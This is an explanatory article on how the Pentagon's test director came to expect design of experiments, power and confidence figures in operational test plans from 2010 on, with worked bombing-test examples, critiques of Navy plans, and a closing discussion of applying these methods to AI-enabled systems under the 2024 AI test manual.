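# Design of experiments in Pentagon operational testing, from the 2010 guidance to AI-enabled systems

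## What the 2010 guidance asked for and why test agencies had to heed it

Design of experiments is the part of statistics that deals with planning tests: which conditions to vary, in what combinations, and how many times, so that the results answer the questions behind the test. The US military uses it to plan operational tests, in which typical troops try to carry out their missions with a new system under realistic conditions. On October 19, 2010, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sent the military's test agencies a two-page memorandum, DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE) in Operational Test* (2010). It listed the elements of experimental design that he looked for when he approved their plans. (DOT&E stands for both the Director and the Director's office.)

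Some Pentagon testers already used design of experiments for individual tests before 2010, but there was no common practice. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research center that gives DOT&E analytical support, has written that until recently the testing of military systems had no standard methodology. In October 2010, the official who could hold up a test put in writing which statistical questions its planners should expect to answer.

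### Who runs the tests and who approves them

A new weapon goes through two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether prototypes meet the technical specifications in the contract, and they usually change the design as results come in. The manufacturer may run these tests itself. Operational testing comes later, uses production models or close equivalents, and checks how well the weapon serves its mission. A radar can meet every specification in the laboratory and still be of little use to a tired crew in bad weather. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that the law bars manufacturers from taking part in operational tests so that they cannot influence the outcome. There is an exception in the Department of Defense's policy on operational testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024),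 which lets a contractor's employees take part to the extent that they would also operate, maintain or support the system on real missions.

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. POGO cites the M16 rifle, which troops received without adequate testing and which failed in combat, as an example of what could happen before then. The Director advises the Secretary of Defense and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. DOT&E's oversight list includes every program that meets the legal definition of a major program and others that the Director adds, for instance because Congress takes a strong interest in them. A major program cannot move beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has delivered its report on the initial operational test.

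The operational test agencies, not DOT&E, run the tests: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. A fifth body, the Joint Interoperability Test Command, certifies that systems can exchange data across the services. For each program, the program manager and the testers write a test and evaluation master plan that records what they will test, why, and with what money. A more detailed test plan follows for each event. For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the master plan and the operational test plans, then analyzes the data separately from the agency that collected them.

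### A bombing test as a designed experiment

A briefing by the Air Force's test center, AFOTEC (2009), introduced the vocabulary of experimental design with the example of hitting a target with a bomb. Factors are the conditions that might affect the result, such as the aircraft's altitude and the type of threat. Levels are the values a factor takes in the test, such as altitudes of 5,000 and 25,000 feet. The example also needs a response variable, which is the result measured on every drop. Miss distance is a natural choice, and DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, a worked example about a precision guided weapon, uses it.

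Suppose the planners pick those two altitudes and two threat conditions, an undefended target and one with a missile battery beside it. Four drops in each of the four combinations makes sixteen drops. To find the effect of altitude, an analyst compares the average miss of the eight high drops with that of the eight low ones. Half the drops in each group faced the battery, so the difference cannot be due to the battery. Regrouping the same sixteen drops by threat condition gives the effect of the threat. The analyst can also see whether the battery matters more at one altitude than at the other, which varying only one condition at a time would not show. If the crews had made every high drop on the undefended target and every low drop near the battery, the two conditions would be confounded, meaning that nobody could tell which had caused a difference.

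Bombs scatter even when conditions stay the same, so a small test can make altitude look important when it is not, or miss an effect that is real. Confidence is one minus the chance of the first mistake. At 80 percent confidence, planners accept a one-in-five chance of a false alarm. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a stated size. If altitude really adds ten meters to the miss distance, a test with 80 percent power for a ten-meter effect has four chances in five of detecting it. If the test fails to detect it, crews go into combat believing that altitude makes no difference. Planners can raise the power by dropping more bombs, accepting lower confidence, or deciding that only larger effects matter.

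### The steps to the memo

The test agencies endorsed the method before Gilmore arrived. At their commanders' request, DOT&E hosted a meeting on February 20, 2009, between technical staff from the Army, Navy, Air Force and joint agencies and two experts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May the commanders and Gilmore's predecessor, Charles McQueary, endorsed the group's findings in a memorandum of agreement, DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009). The group thought the method deserved "serious consideration in every case". It wanted planning to start early, with one team that included contractor, developmental and operational testers, an expert in test design, and the officials who would have to approve the result. It also wanted early tests, even of components, to guide later ones.

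The 2009 group cautioned that design of experiments "will not necessarily reduce the scope of resources for adequate testing", so a planner who tells a program manager that it will cut test runs is promising more than the group did. The group also said that each agency would need its own cadre of people trained in the method.

Gilmore took office that September, and on November 24 he sent his staff a memo on priorities, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Initiatives* (2009). The memo discussed design of experiments as part of integrating developmental and operational testing. Gilmore complained that early tests lacked realism, so failures stayed hidden until the end of a program, when fixing them was expensive and often impossible. If testers varied realistic conditions from the start, they could find out which factors mattered and build the final operational test around those. Gilmore also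 told his staff that "whenever possible" their evaluations must assess the confidence and power of a test and include some measure of how well it covered the operational envelope, the full range of conditions in which troops will use the system.

Some people in the Pentagon still considered the matter unsettled. A March briefing for its developmental test office, *Use of Design of Experiments to Determine the Critical Technical Parameters* (Mosser-Kerner and Quintrall, 2010), included the limitations of "classical" design of experiments on its agenda.

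### The five elements

The October memo went to the heads of all five test agencies, the services' test executives and DOT&E's own staff. In it, DOT&E defined a designed experiment as a test planned to determine the effect of one or more factors on one or more measured responses. Subject matter experts, including operators and engineers, were to decide the questions, factors and levels at the outset. Statisticians could not have done this alone, because a planner cannot learn from statistics that crews drop bombs from 25,000 feet. Gilmore then listed what he was looking for.

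He began with the goal of the experiment, which should reflect "end-to-end mission effectiveness in an operationally realistic environment". For the bomb, that means testing the whole chain, from the crew's planning and takeoff to the destruction of the target, not just the guidance kit.

Gilmore next asked for quantitative response variables tied to the mission, for both effectiveness (can the unit do its job with the system?) and suitability (can the unit keep the system working in the field?). He noted that these might be the program's Key Performance Parameters, the main requirements a system has to meet, "but most likely there will be others". A system can meet every formal requirement and still not help anyone win a fight, and a test that measures only the requirements will not reveal this. Nine months earlier, *Reporting of OT&E Results* (Gilmore, 2010) had required every operational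 test plan submitted to DOT&E from then on to acknowledge explicitly that the test agencies would judge systems by their use in combat missions.

In the memo, Gilmore asked planners to cover the factors broadly across their applicable levels, but also to use what they already knew "to concentrate on the factors of most interest". Both requests are reasonable, but no test budget allows both in full. If earlier flights have shown that air temperature barely affects miss distance, the planner can leave it out and use the drops to test altitude and threat. Without such evidence, leaving temperature out is a risk, and the plan should justify it.

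To supply that evidence, Gilmore also asked for a method of "strategically varying factors across both developmental and operational testing". DOT&E's guided-weapon example has 60 runs in which the weapon stays attached to the aircraft, 30 in developmental testing and 30 in integrated testing, which serves both developmental and operational testers. Only four shots in that phase are live. By the time the operational test begins, its planners have a good deal of data on miss distance under different conditions.

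The last element was power and confidence, for the responses "for which it makes sense". Gilmore wanted these figures because they help answer "how much testing is enough?" and let decision-makers weigh the cost of more runs against the confidence they want in the results. A general who hears only that a test has 16 drops has little basis for judging whether that is enough. If the planner adds that the test would probably miss a ten-meter effect with 16 drops and probably detect it with 30, the general can decide whether detecting it is worth the cost of 14 more drops.

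Gilmore wanted substance rather than a "'cookbook' or template approach", because each program is unique and would need "thoughtful tradeoffs". Planners could put the material in the plans themselves or send it to DOT&E separately, and they could refine it with each revision. He also promised a two-year roadmap for putting the approach into practice. Warner, DOT&E's science advisor, later described its progress in *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (2013). DOT&E did eventually publish a checklist of sorts, which cites the 2010 memo. It covers the goals for each stage of testing, a quantitative measure for each goal, the factors and levels, how testers would vary and control them, complete designs for the initial operational test, and analysis plans to support the power calculations.

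### Guidance, with a veto behind it

Accounts at the time differed, at least in wording, on whether the 2010 memo was compulsory. *Design of experiments for information technology systems*, a 2012 Naval Postgraduate School article, presents it in the context of "recent mandates". Gilmore called it guidance and used the phrase "looking for" throughout. He had been stricter in a November 2009 memo, which told his staff that, for new or restructured programs, DOT&E "will not approve" master plans lacking a reliability growth curve (a projection of how a system's reliability should improve during development) or a software equivalent. Neither memo contains such a rule about experimental design. Gilmore's later wording also suggests that he was recommending the method rather than requiring it. In his annual report for fiscal 2014, excerpted in beSpacific's *DOT&E FY2014 Annual Report*, he wrote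 that he had "required" thorough operational tests and "advocated" design of experiments as an efficient way to get them.

Yet the list in the October memo opens with the elements he is looking for "when I approve TEMPs and Test Plans" (TEMPs are the master plans), and his power to approve those plans gave the memo its force. Under the current instruction, nobody may conduct an operational test of a program on DOT&E's oversight list until DOT&E has approved the test plan, the master plan and the resources. If DOT&E refuses a plan, the test is delayed, which can hold up production.

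Test agencies also had to follow a plan once it was approved. According to Inside Defense's *Gilmore directs services not make unilateral changes test plans*, Gilmore told the services in December 2012 that they had to carry out every element of an approved plan by the end of the test, barring significant unforeseen circumstances.

The method was therefore formally optional. An agency could propose and defend a different kind of test, but it could not expect the Director's approval unless its plan showed how many runs were enough. In June 2013, Gilmore rebuked the Navy's test agency in DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013) and wrote that all the agencies had adopted the practice "to varying degrees". The Director's veto covered only programs on DOT&E's list; under current policy, master plans for other programs go to the official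 who decides whether each one advances.

### The wording in force since 2024

On December 9, 2024, the Pentagon issued a new policy on operational testing, DoD Instruction 5000.98, approved by Douglas C. Schmidt, then the Director. It contains less of the 2010 memo's language than readers might expect. The phrase "design of experiments" appears only once, in a parenthesis. Testers "will use the latest advances in science", and the instruction lists "design of experiments, statistical inference methods, or big data analytics" as examples. Planners will develop test plans with an equally broad set of tools, "applied mathematics, statistics, inference methods, or related science-based test and analysis methods". The instruction also emphasizes Bayesian methods, which update an estimate as each new batch of data arrives, as a way to revise plans throughout a program.

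The companion *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), which replaced DOT&E's earlier guidebook for master plans, does not contain the phrase. But its table of what a master plan must include keeps the substance of Gilmore's list. For each test event, planners must give the objective, the scope and the number of runs, and describe the "relevant response variables (e.g., factors and levels)". They must also report statistical measures such as power and confidence, but only "where appropriate", a qualification much like Gilmore's own. The manual's "must include" is stronger wording than the 2010 memo's "looking for".

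The manual's wording also presents factors and levels as examples of response variables, which is wrong and could confuse a newcomer. In the bombing test, miss distance is the response and altitude is a factor, so a plan that lists altitude as a response would be wrong. The line is best read as a request for both the response variables and the factors with their levels.

These documents still appear to govern. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, shows no replacement for the instruction. DOT&E is much smaller since the staff cuts of 2025 but still supports the method. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which went to Congress that March, Carroll P. Quade, performing the duties of the Director, wrote that the office "remains an advocate of DOE" and of the statistical analysis that goes with it, as a way to get the most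 information from scarce resources. Gilmore had used a similar word for fiscal 2014. Quade also announced that DOT&E and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals, so the 2024 wording may not last long.

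## Designing a test and finding the faults in a plan

To get DOT&E's approval, a planner has to turn the five elements of the 2010 memo into a list of runs. Most of this work involves no mathematics. In slides included in DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), the instructors of a course for DOT&E's staff called planning "just plain hard work" and warned that if the planning is wrong, the design is meaningless.

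### From a goal to a list of runs

The planner first states the goal. "Check the bomb's accuracy" is too vague to determine which test runs are needed. In June 2013, DOT&E gave the Navy's test agency a better pattern, which was to characterize miss distance under realistic conditions by estimating main effects and two-factor interactions, and to name the factors that testers will control. A main effect is the average change in the response when one factor changes. A two-factor interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, as when jamming increases miss distance more for bombs dropped from high altitude.

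Testers next choose the response, which should be a measurement rather than a yes-or-no result where possible. The course slides replace "hit or miss" with miss distance, and "detected or not" with the time or range of detection.

The planner and the operators then list every condition that might affect the response and decide whether to vary each one deliberately, hold it constant, or let it vary and record it. The slides suggest considering how much the factor is likely to change performance and how often troops will encounter each of its levels. A factor with a large effect belongs in the design if all its levels are common. If one level is rare, a few demonstration runs at that level may be enough.

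The choice of design depends on how many factors remain and what testers can physically do. A full factorial design runs every combination of factor levels. With two levels per factor, three factors need eight runs and seven need 128. A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of those combinations. To learn how seven factors affected a targeting pod's error in locating targets, Air Force testers working on new F-15 software planned 38 test events, made up of a quarter of the 128 combinations plus a few runs at middle settings.

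When a test uses only a fraction of the possible combinations, some effects can't be separated. Suppose a planner has three factors (altitude, range and jamming) and can run only four of the eight combinations: low and short with jamming, high and long with jamming, low and long without jamming, and high and short without jamming. Each setting of each factor appears in two of the four drops. But if the jammed drops miss by more, the cause could be the jamming or an interaction between altitude and range, because both would produce the same pattern in these drops.

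Statisticians grade fractional designs by their resolution, which a reviewer should ask for. A resolution III design, like this one, may not separate main effects from two-factor interactions. A resolution IV design does, but it may not separate some two-factor interactions from one another. A resolution V design separates all the main effects and two-factor interactions.

For an optimal design, a computer picks the set of runs that scores best on a mathematical criterion. D-optimal designs aim for precise estimates of the effects, and I-optimal designs for precise predictions across the operational envelope. Optimal designs suit tests with an awkward number of runs or with impossible combinations of factor levels. In one jammer test that DOT&E describes, the older jammer worked on only one of the two aircraft variants, which ruled out a full factorial design.

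Response surface designs add intermediate levels so that the analyst can fit a curve. If a test uses only two altitudes, the analyst can't tell whether performance changes steadily between them or drops sharply partway. For a test of how far from a Navy cargo ship a simulated mine would go off, analysts favored a 28-run design. It had five levels each of speed and distance, with the system that reduces the ship's magnetic signature on or off.

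The planner should also write down the statistical model, which is the equation the analyst will fit to the results. Fitting one model to all the runs gives more precise estimates than analyzing each condition separately. DOT&E gives an example with 12 runs, three in each of four combinations of target speed and countermeasures. Analyzing all 12 together reduced the uncertainty around each condition's average by 25 to 50 percent. This works only if the results vary by about the same amount in all four conditions, which the analyst has to check.

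Finally, planners have to decide the order of the runs. If a crew fires all its short-range shots first, it will have had more practice by the time it fires the long ones, and long range will look easier than it is. A random order prevents this. When a factor is hard to change, such as the test site, planners can group the runs into blocks or use a split-plot design, which accounts for the restricted order in the analysis. DOT&E, in its guide to master plans, asks planners to note whichever technique they use.

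### Why small designs can work

With all 128 combinations of seven two-level factors, an analyst could estimate 128 quantities: the overall average, seven main effects, 21 two-factor interactions, and 99 interactions among three or more factors. Analysts who use small designs forgo estimating those 99 because a few main effects and low-order interactions dominate most systems, a principle statisticians call sparsity of effects. Gilmore relied on this principle in DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), a July memo to all five test agencies, when he called second-order models (main effects, two-factor interactions and simple curves) adequate for most operational tests.

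The principle is a generalization from experience, and it can fail. If jamming matters only when a crew drops the bomb from high altitude and long range, three factors are acting together, and a test that runs only a small fraction of the possible combinations may miss the effect or attribute it to the wrong factor. Luis Cortes, an engineer at a Navy warfare center, reanalyzed a 1996 test of a ship's radar and found results that fit the principle. In 32 simulated runs with five factors, three main effects and one weak interaction accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in detection range. Sea state seemed to have no effect, which made Cortes suspect the simulator. One simulated radar is weak evidence for a general rule, so a planner should ask the engineers whether they expect any three-way effects and reserve a few runs to check the model's predictions.

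### An invented example with 40 drops

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a planner has 40 bombs and three two-level factors, altitude, range and jamming. Dropping five bombs in each of the eight combinations puts 20 drops at each level of every factor. Under fixed conditions, the miss distance has a standard deviation of 4 meters. The true effect of high altitude is to add 4 meters, or one standard deviation, to the average miss. The planner wants 95 percent confidence.

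The approximate formula is:

power = Φ(difference / standard error − 1.96)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and 1.96 is the cutoff for 95 percent confidence. The standard error, the typical error in the estimated difference between the two groups of 20, is 4 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 1.26 meters. The power is therefore Φ(4/1.26 − 1.96), or about 88 percent. Software gives a slightly lower figure because it accounts for estimating the scatter from the same drops. The 40 drops give the same power to detect an equal shift from range or jamming.

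The testers could instead record only hits and misses, counting a bomb as a hit if it lands within about 13 meters. The same 4-meter shift then lowers the hit rate from 90 percent to 61 percent. The standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.61 × 0.39/20), or about 0.128, and the power falls to Φ(0.29/0.128 − 1.96), or about 62 percent. Getting back to 88 percent takes about 80 drops, 40 more than if the testers measured how far each bomb missed.

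Interactions are harder to detect. If high altitude reduces accuracy by 4 meters more with jamming than without it, the analyst has to compare four groups of ten drops to detect the difference. The standard error doubles, and power is only about 35 percent, even with measured distances. A plan that includes estimating interactions should therefore report the power for them, which is lower than the power for main effects.

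### What Gilmore found in the Navy's plans

Gilmore's June 2013 memo to the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force is a good guide for reviewers because it cites actual plans. He found that most of the agency's designs focused only on verifying the written requirements.

The draft test plan for the Evolved Sea Sparrow, a missile that defends ships against incoming missiles, concentrated on attacks by a single target because the requirement was defined narrowly. The Navy, however, uses the missile against raids of two or more. A reviewer can catch this problem by comparing the plan's factors with how the fleet will fight.

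Nearly every plan also based its number of runs on one overall average, which the agency would compare with one required value. Gilmore gave the extreme case of a system that always fails in one condition and always works in another, so its average of 50 percent describes its performance in neither. The course slides include a real example from the Virginia-class submarine. Its average rate of mine detection seemed to have dropped between two tests, but the second minefield contained a different mix of mines, and the upgraded sonar's performance had not changed significantly. Gilmore did allow a single comparison with a threshold where testers cannot vary any factors, or where they must prove that a system meets the threshold, as with body armor.

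Other plans identified an important factor but only recorded it instead of controlling it, so some of its levels might never occur in the test. For the assault ship LHA-6, the planners varied whether threats came from one direction or several, but left the exact angle of arrival to chance. The angle could matter because the ship's guns are not arranged symmetrically. Testers could have set the angle, since they were steering the targets by remote control.

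The clearest case of confounding was in the test of the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS), a guided rocket. Testers flew every low-altitude run at short range and every high-altitude run at long range. Performance differed between the two groups, but nobody could tell whether altitude or range was the main cause. More runs in the same pattern would not have helped. Gilmore accepted that test sites and ocean conditions sometimes force such a design, but he had also seen it used where it was easy to avoid.

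### Checks to make before the first run

In the July memo, Gilmore recommended checks that a planner can make before collecting data. The most important is factor-level power, the chance of detecting the effect of each factor separately. Power for an overall average depends on the number of runs, not on how they are spread across the test conditions. In the invented example, 40 drops would give more than 99 percent power to detect a 4-meter difference between the overall average and a required value. Power would be just as high even if the crews made every low drop at short range and every high drop at long range, as in the APKWS test.

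A correlation coefficient measures how closely two factors move together across the planned runs. Zero is ideal, and plus or minus one means complete confounding. The variance inflation factor combines a factor's correlations with all the other factors into one number. Its ideal value is 1, and DOT&E advises keeping it below 5. These correlations multiply the uncertainty about the factor's effect by the square root of that number, so a value of 5 more than doubles the uncertainty.

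A plan can pass that check and still have low power, so a reviewer needs both the variance inflation factor and the power. Suppose the crews in the invented example make 18 of the 20 low drops at short range and 18 of the 20 high drops at long range. The correlation between altitude and range is 0.8, and the variance inflation factor is about 2.8, well under 5. But the power to detect the altitude effect falls from 88 percent to about 47 percent.

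Prediction variance measures how uncertain the model's estimate will be at a given point in the operational envelope. A planner can calculate it before the test, relative to the scatter between runs, and use it to compare designs. In DOT&E's illustration, one design keeps this relative variance below 4 across nearly 80 percent of the envelope, and another does so across only about 55 percent. It also helps to know where the variance is high, since troops may expect to fight there.

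Gilmore wrote that he began his reviews with the choice of responses, factors, levels and model. Software will not detect that a planner forgot to include jamming as a factor.

### Objections from testers

Rick Kass pointed out in the *ITEA Journal* in June 2015 that requirements often set a pass-or-fail standard. If a missile must hit 80 percent of the time, measuring its miss distance in meters may not seem to test that requirement. Gilmore replied that planners should still make a great effort to find a related continuous measure. The analyst can then convert the result into a probability.

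In a DOT&E example, an aircraft has about six hours to find a target and succeeds in seven of ten searches. Counting successes gives 82 percent confidence that the true detection rate is above one half. Using the detection times, and treating each failed search as one that would have taken longer than the time available, raises the confidence to 93 percent. This method depends on choosing the right curve for the detection times. It also doesn't help with every kind of failure. If a rocket motor never ignites, for example, the miss distance doesn't measure how well the guidance works, so the planner still needs a large sample to study such failures.

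Some testers objected that nobody knows the scatter before the test, so any power figure is guesswork. Gilmore answered that planners can estimate it from older systems, simulations, engineering judgment and earlier phases of testing, but those estimates can still be badly wrong. In the 2012 operational test of the Apache Block III helicopter, planners assumed the effects they cared about would be as large as the scatter. The scatter turned out to be much larger than they expected. The 28 missions flown had 85 to 89 percent power under the original assumption, but only 46 to 50 percent if the effects were half as large relative to the scatter. A planner who shows both sets of figures beforehand gives the approving official a fairer picture of the risk.

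The Navy agency's manual warned that adding conditions can "exponentially grow the size of the test". Gilmore replied that this is true of factorial designs but not of many others. In the invented example, the planner could add a fourth two-level factor by using half of the 16 combinations, with five drops in each. The test would still have 40 drops, with 20 at each level of every factor, so the power for main effects would barely change, although some interactions could no longer be told apart. In the mine study, going from two factors to four with the same number of runs lowered power by only 5.75 percent on average.

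The manual's argument was stronger for factors with many categories. Another F-15 test compared six jamming techniques in 48 events. Its power to detect an effect of two standard deviations was at least 95 percent for the other factors but only 55 percent for the jamming technique.

Gilmore added that dropping a factor seldom saves many runs, because each run also helps to estimate the effects of the others.

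### Evidence that the guidance made a difference

The case studies in the 2013 appendices show what designed tests can do, but they mostly compare calculations. Early deployment to Iraq disrupted the original plan for the Army's test of the Mobile Gun System, an armored vehicle with a large gun. Testers ran 16 missions, none in forest or desert. At 80 percent confidence, the test's power ranged from 0 to 53 percent depending on the factor. Analysts calculated that an optimal choice of 16 missions would have given 37 to 72 percent. Nobody ran those missions, so it is unknown whether they would have changed the verdict on the vehicle.

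The most dramatic figures are in Cortes's radar study, where he calculated that the 1996 approach needed 2,880 simulated targets to assess 12 detection requirements properly and that a designed test would have needed 252. But the testers in 1996 actually used 670, partly for other purposes, so the real saving would have been smaller. The appendices' estimate for a chemical detector is also hypothetical. By that estimate, a test would need 80 trials if testers measured detection times, compared with 224 if they recorded only whether the detector made a detection.

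Two of the cases include results from tests that used the method. The Apache test found no significant difference in average mission score between the new helicopter and the old one, but missions with drone support tended to go worse. Five of the 15 missions with drone support failed completely, compared with none of the 13 without it. The analysts concluded that crews needed better tactics for working with drones, and planned a follow-up test that would vary the quality and timing of the information crews received.

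The chemical detector went through four rounds of designed developmental tests. The second round produced about 10,000 data points. The third needed fewer than 1,000 to get similar results, because the evaluators had by then learned how much the readings varied. This is the best evidence in the collection that the method can reduce the number of test runs, though it compares one designed test with another.

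In *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later*, an IDA review for DOT&E, Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019) cite a 2010 report that found only a few programs using design of experiments, and write that testers applied it routinely by 2019. They count 503 courses in statistics and experimental design between 2007 and 2019, with 7,313 students. They credit DOT&E's initiatives and memos for much of the change, which is plausible, but the training began before the 2010 memo.

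The savings that Wojton and colleagues report come mainly from outside operational testing. A contractor's chief engineer estimated that a designed vibration test of missiles on the F-35 saved $15 million. A Pentagon center that helps programs with the statistics of developmental testing said it had saved or avoided more than $197 million in costs across 71 programs and projects. Neither figure comes from comparing designed tests with similar conventional ones. Wojton and colleagues also found that case studies usually described the benefits of testing in words rather than money, and that the services had no standard way of accounting for its costs, so analysts could not weigh the benefits against the costs.

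## How the requirement reaches AI-enabled systems, and who can enforce it

The Pentagon issued a manual for testing AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the same day in December 2024 as its general instruction on operational testing. The manual covers AI-enabled systems, meaning anything that runs on AI "in whole or in part", and autonomous systems, which can make decisions without a person stepping in. It applies whichever route a program takes through the acquisition system, and whether or not the program is secret. For example, a program manager buying a drone that picks out vehicles in its own video feed has to follow it.

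### What the AI manual requires

Testers must judge these systems "with scientific rigor" and include robust statistical analysis, but the AI manual never mentions design of experiments by name. The Department of Defense's general instruction gives it as an example of a suitable method, while the corresponding sentence in the AI manual gives differential, combinatorial and fuzz testing instead.

All three come from software engineering. In differential testing, testers give the same input to similar programs and treat differing outputs as a sign of a fault. In fuzz testing, they feed a program random and unexpected inputs. In combinatorial testing, they work systematically through combinations of input values. These methods mostly find faults. On their own, they don't estimate how much fog or jamming degrades a system's performance, which is what Gilmore wanted to know in 2010.

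Still, a planner can't ignore Gilmore's questions. The AI manual directs test agencies to plan operational tests under the general instruction and to follow the Department of Defense's master-plan manual, which keeps the substance of Gilmore's list. The AI manual also requires testers to define the operational space and explain the system's performance "across the full space", which is close to characterization. A program manager could propose another way to do that, but a plan that named no factors and gave no number of runs would fall short of the master-plan manual, whether or not the system used AI.

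The AI manual also gives the program manager new duties. The manager must get the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and must set the criteria that will trigger more testing once troops have the system. The test team has to include AI experts. Testers are also supposed to help shape the contract so that it gives them access to the developer's data, trained models and training methods. Early agreement matters because a developer who has not agreed to hand over the training data may refuse later, and the testers would then struggle to tell whether their test conditions were new to the model.

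### Systems the manual leaves out

The Department focused the manual on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled, because it considered this "the most mature area" for test procedures. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The Department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these types mature.

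That leaves out every system built on a large language model, including chatbots and AI agents. The text isn't entirely consistent about this, because it requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which are mainly a problem with generative AI. The glossary defines hallucinations as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

The exclusion does not exempt generative systems from operational testing. The general instruction applies to systems acquired through the defense acquisition system regardless of their technology, so the manager of a language-model program on DOT&E's oversight list still needs an approved plan. But the manager has no official procedure for the parts of the test specific to the technology.

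The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the manual since. DOT&E promised an overhaul of test policy in March 2026. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the end of 2026 as the target for revising the department-wide test policies. GAO had asked for testers to be involved earlier, more iterative testing, wider use of digital models of weapons, and regular feedback from users. None of its 13 recommendations concerns the exclusion of generative AI, so the Department could meet its target without ending that exclusion.

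### The case for designed experiments

In an October 2023 briefing, before the manual, Kristen Alexander, then DOT&E's Chief Learning and Artificial Intelligence Officer, warned that the services might field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests of them (*DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Alexander 2023). The research priorities she listed included defining "test adequacy" for AI and testing systems that change over time, "potentially in real time".

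Alexander's slides do not mention design of experiments either. Fourteen months later, the manual instructed the test agencies to define their own adequacy criteria and gave some examples. So DOT&E adopted the goal of adequate testing as policy but left much of the research question to the people writing the plans.

Together, the two documents supply most of the premises of an argument for using designed experiments on AI, though neither works the argument out. The premises are that commanders need to know where a system works and where it fails, which an overall average can't show; that performance depends on conditions testers can identify and vary; that results under the tested conditions are informative about the conditions in between; and that the system troops receive behaves like the one tested.

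Testers need to know where an AI-enabled system fails as much as they did for the weapons in the Navy's plans, but it is less certain that they can identify the right conditions to test. The Department of Defense warns in its AI manual that models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on operating conditions. Testers therefore have good reason to vary conditions deliberately instead of accepting whatever occurs during the test, but also to doubt their list of factors. Operators know from experience that altitude affects a bomb's accuracy. They are much less likely to know that a vehicle detector relies on, say, the color of the road, because they have less experience with such systems and nobody programmed it to do so. Testers can look for factors in the developer's training data, where any rare condition is an obvious candidate.

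### When small changes have large effects

The remaining premises face a more serious objection. Testers can sample only a few points in the operational envelope, so their conclusions about the rest depend on performance changing fairly smoothly and on a few effects dominating. A learned model need not behave that way. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can completely change a classifier's answer. If that happens in the field, good results in light and thick haze don't guarantee a good result in moderate haze.

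Pentagon test officials have raised part of this problem themselves. On the Defense Department page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office for developmental testing calls the difficulty of comprehensive testing the "key feature" of testing AI and says the necessary tools and methods are still emerging.

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone fails in a pocket of conditions that makes up 1 percent of its operational envelope. If testers choose 40 sets of conditions at random, the chance that none falls in the pocket is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 percent. They would need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once. A factorial design with runs only at the corners of the envelope would never find a pocket in the middle, however many times the testers repeated it.

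The best reply is that an operational test measures the mission, not the model. In 2010 Gilmore asked for tests to evaluate end-to-end mission effectiveness, and the AI manual likewise has testers focus on the model as part of a whole system with its users. A single wrong answer from the model may do no harm if the drone looks again or the operator notices. Suppose the detector unpredictably misses a vehicle in 30 percent of looks, and the drone gets ten looks as it approaches. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the vehicle every time is about six in a million. The model's answers can be erratic from one look to the next while a mission-level measure, such as the time taken to find the vehicle, changes gradually with range or haze.

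This helps less when the misses are not independent, and often they won't be. If unusual camouflage causes the first miss, it will probably cause the next nine too, so ten looks help little more than one. The reply is also weak for a system that acts on a single answer before anyone can correct it. A pocket that covers 1 percent of conditions also matters much more once an opponent finds it and arranges to fight there. The manual does require testing against deliberate attempts to deceive the model, but that testing has to search for weak points, and a test that samples typical conditions does this poorly.

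Simulation could narrow the gap between the two sides. Three hundred simulated flights may be feasible when 300 live ones are not, and the Department wants testers to automate as much as they can and to use simulation to explore the operational space and its failure states. But the simulation would have to reproduce whatever detail triggers the failure. All 300 runs will pass if, for example, the failure comes from the way dust scatters light and the simulation models that scattering too simply.

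The premise that the tested system matches the fielded one may not hold, because developers retrain models, sometimes between test events. According to the manual, even retraining a model on the same data can produce a different model. The invented bombing test from earlier had 40 drops and 88 percent power to detect a four-meter effect of altitude. Suppose the bomb's guidance now uses a learned model that the developer replaces halfway through the test. If altitude affects the two versions differently, the testers have, in effect, two tests of 20 drops, each with about 61 percent power. If the crews also made most of their high-altitude drops before the change, altitude and software version would be confounded.

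Planners can deal with some of this using ordinary methods, such as freezing the software for the length of the test, or treating the version as a factor and balancing the other conditions within each version. The manual requires test plans to disclose when and how often models are trained, so a reviewer can at least check. After fielding, the manual relies on monitoring, on detecting drift in the data, and on the program manager's criteria for testing again. Repeating a small designed test on each new version would fit this approach, but each repetition would need funding.

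Critics can point to well-established laboratory results about models, but these don't establish how often whole missions fail. Advocates can draw on years of designed tests of radars, missiles and helicopters, though learned systems may not behave as regularly. Alexander listed four pilot cases, on adversarial AI, a robotic combat vehicle, unmanned underwater vehicles and electronic warfare systems that adapt to signals, but the slides contain no results from them. Testers could check the statistical model fairly by fitting it to a designed test of an AI-enabled system, predicting the outcome under conditions they had held back, then running those conditions and comparing. Until they have done this for a range of systems, a reviewer should treat predictions between test points as hypotheses and ask which runs in the plan would reveal whether they were wrong.

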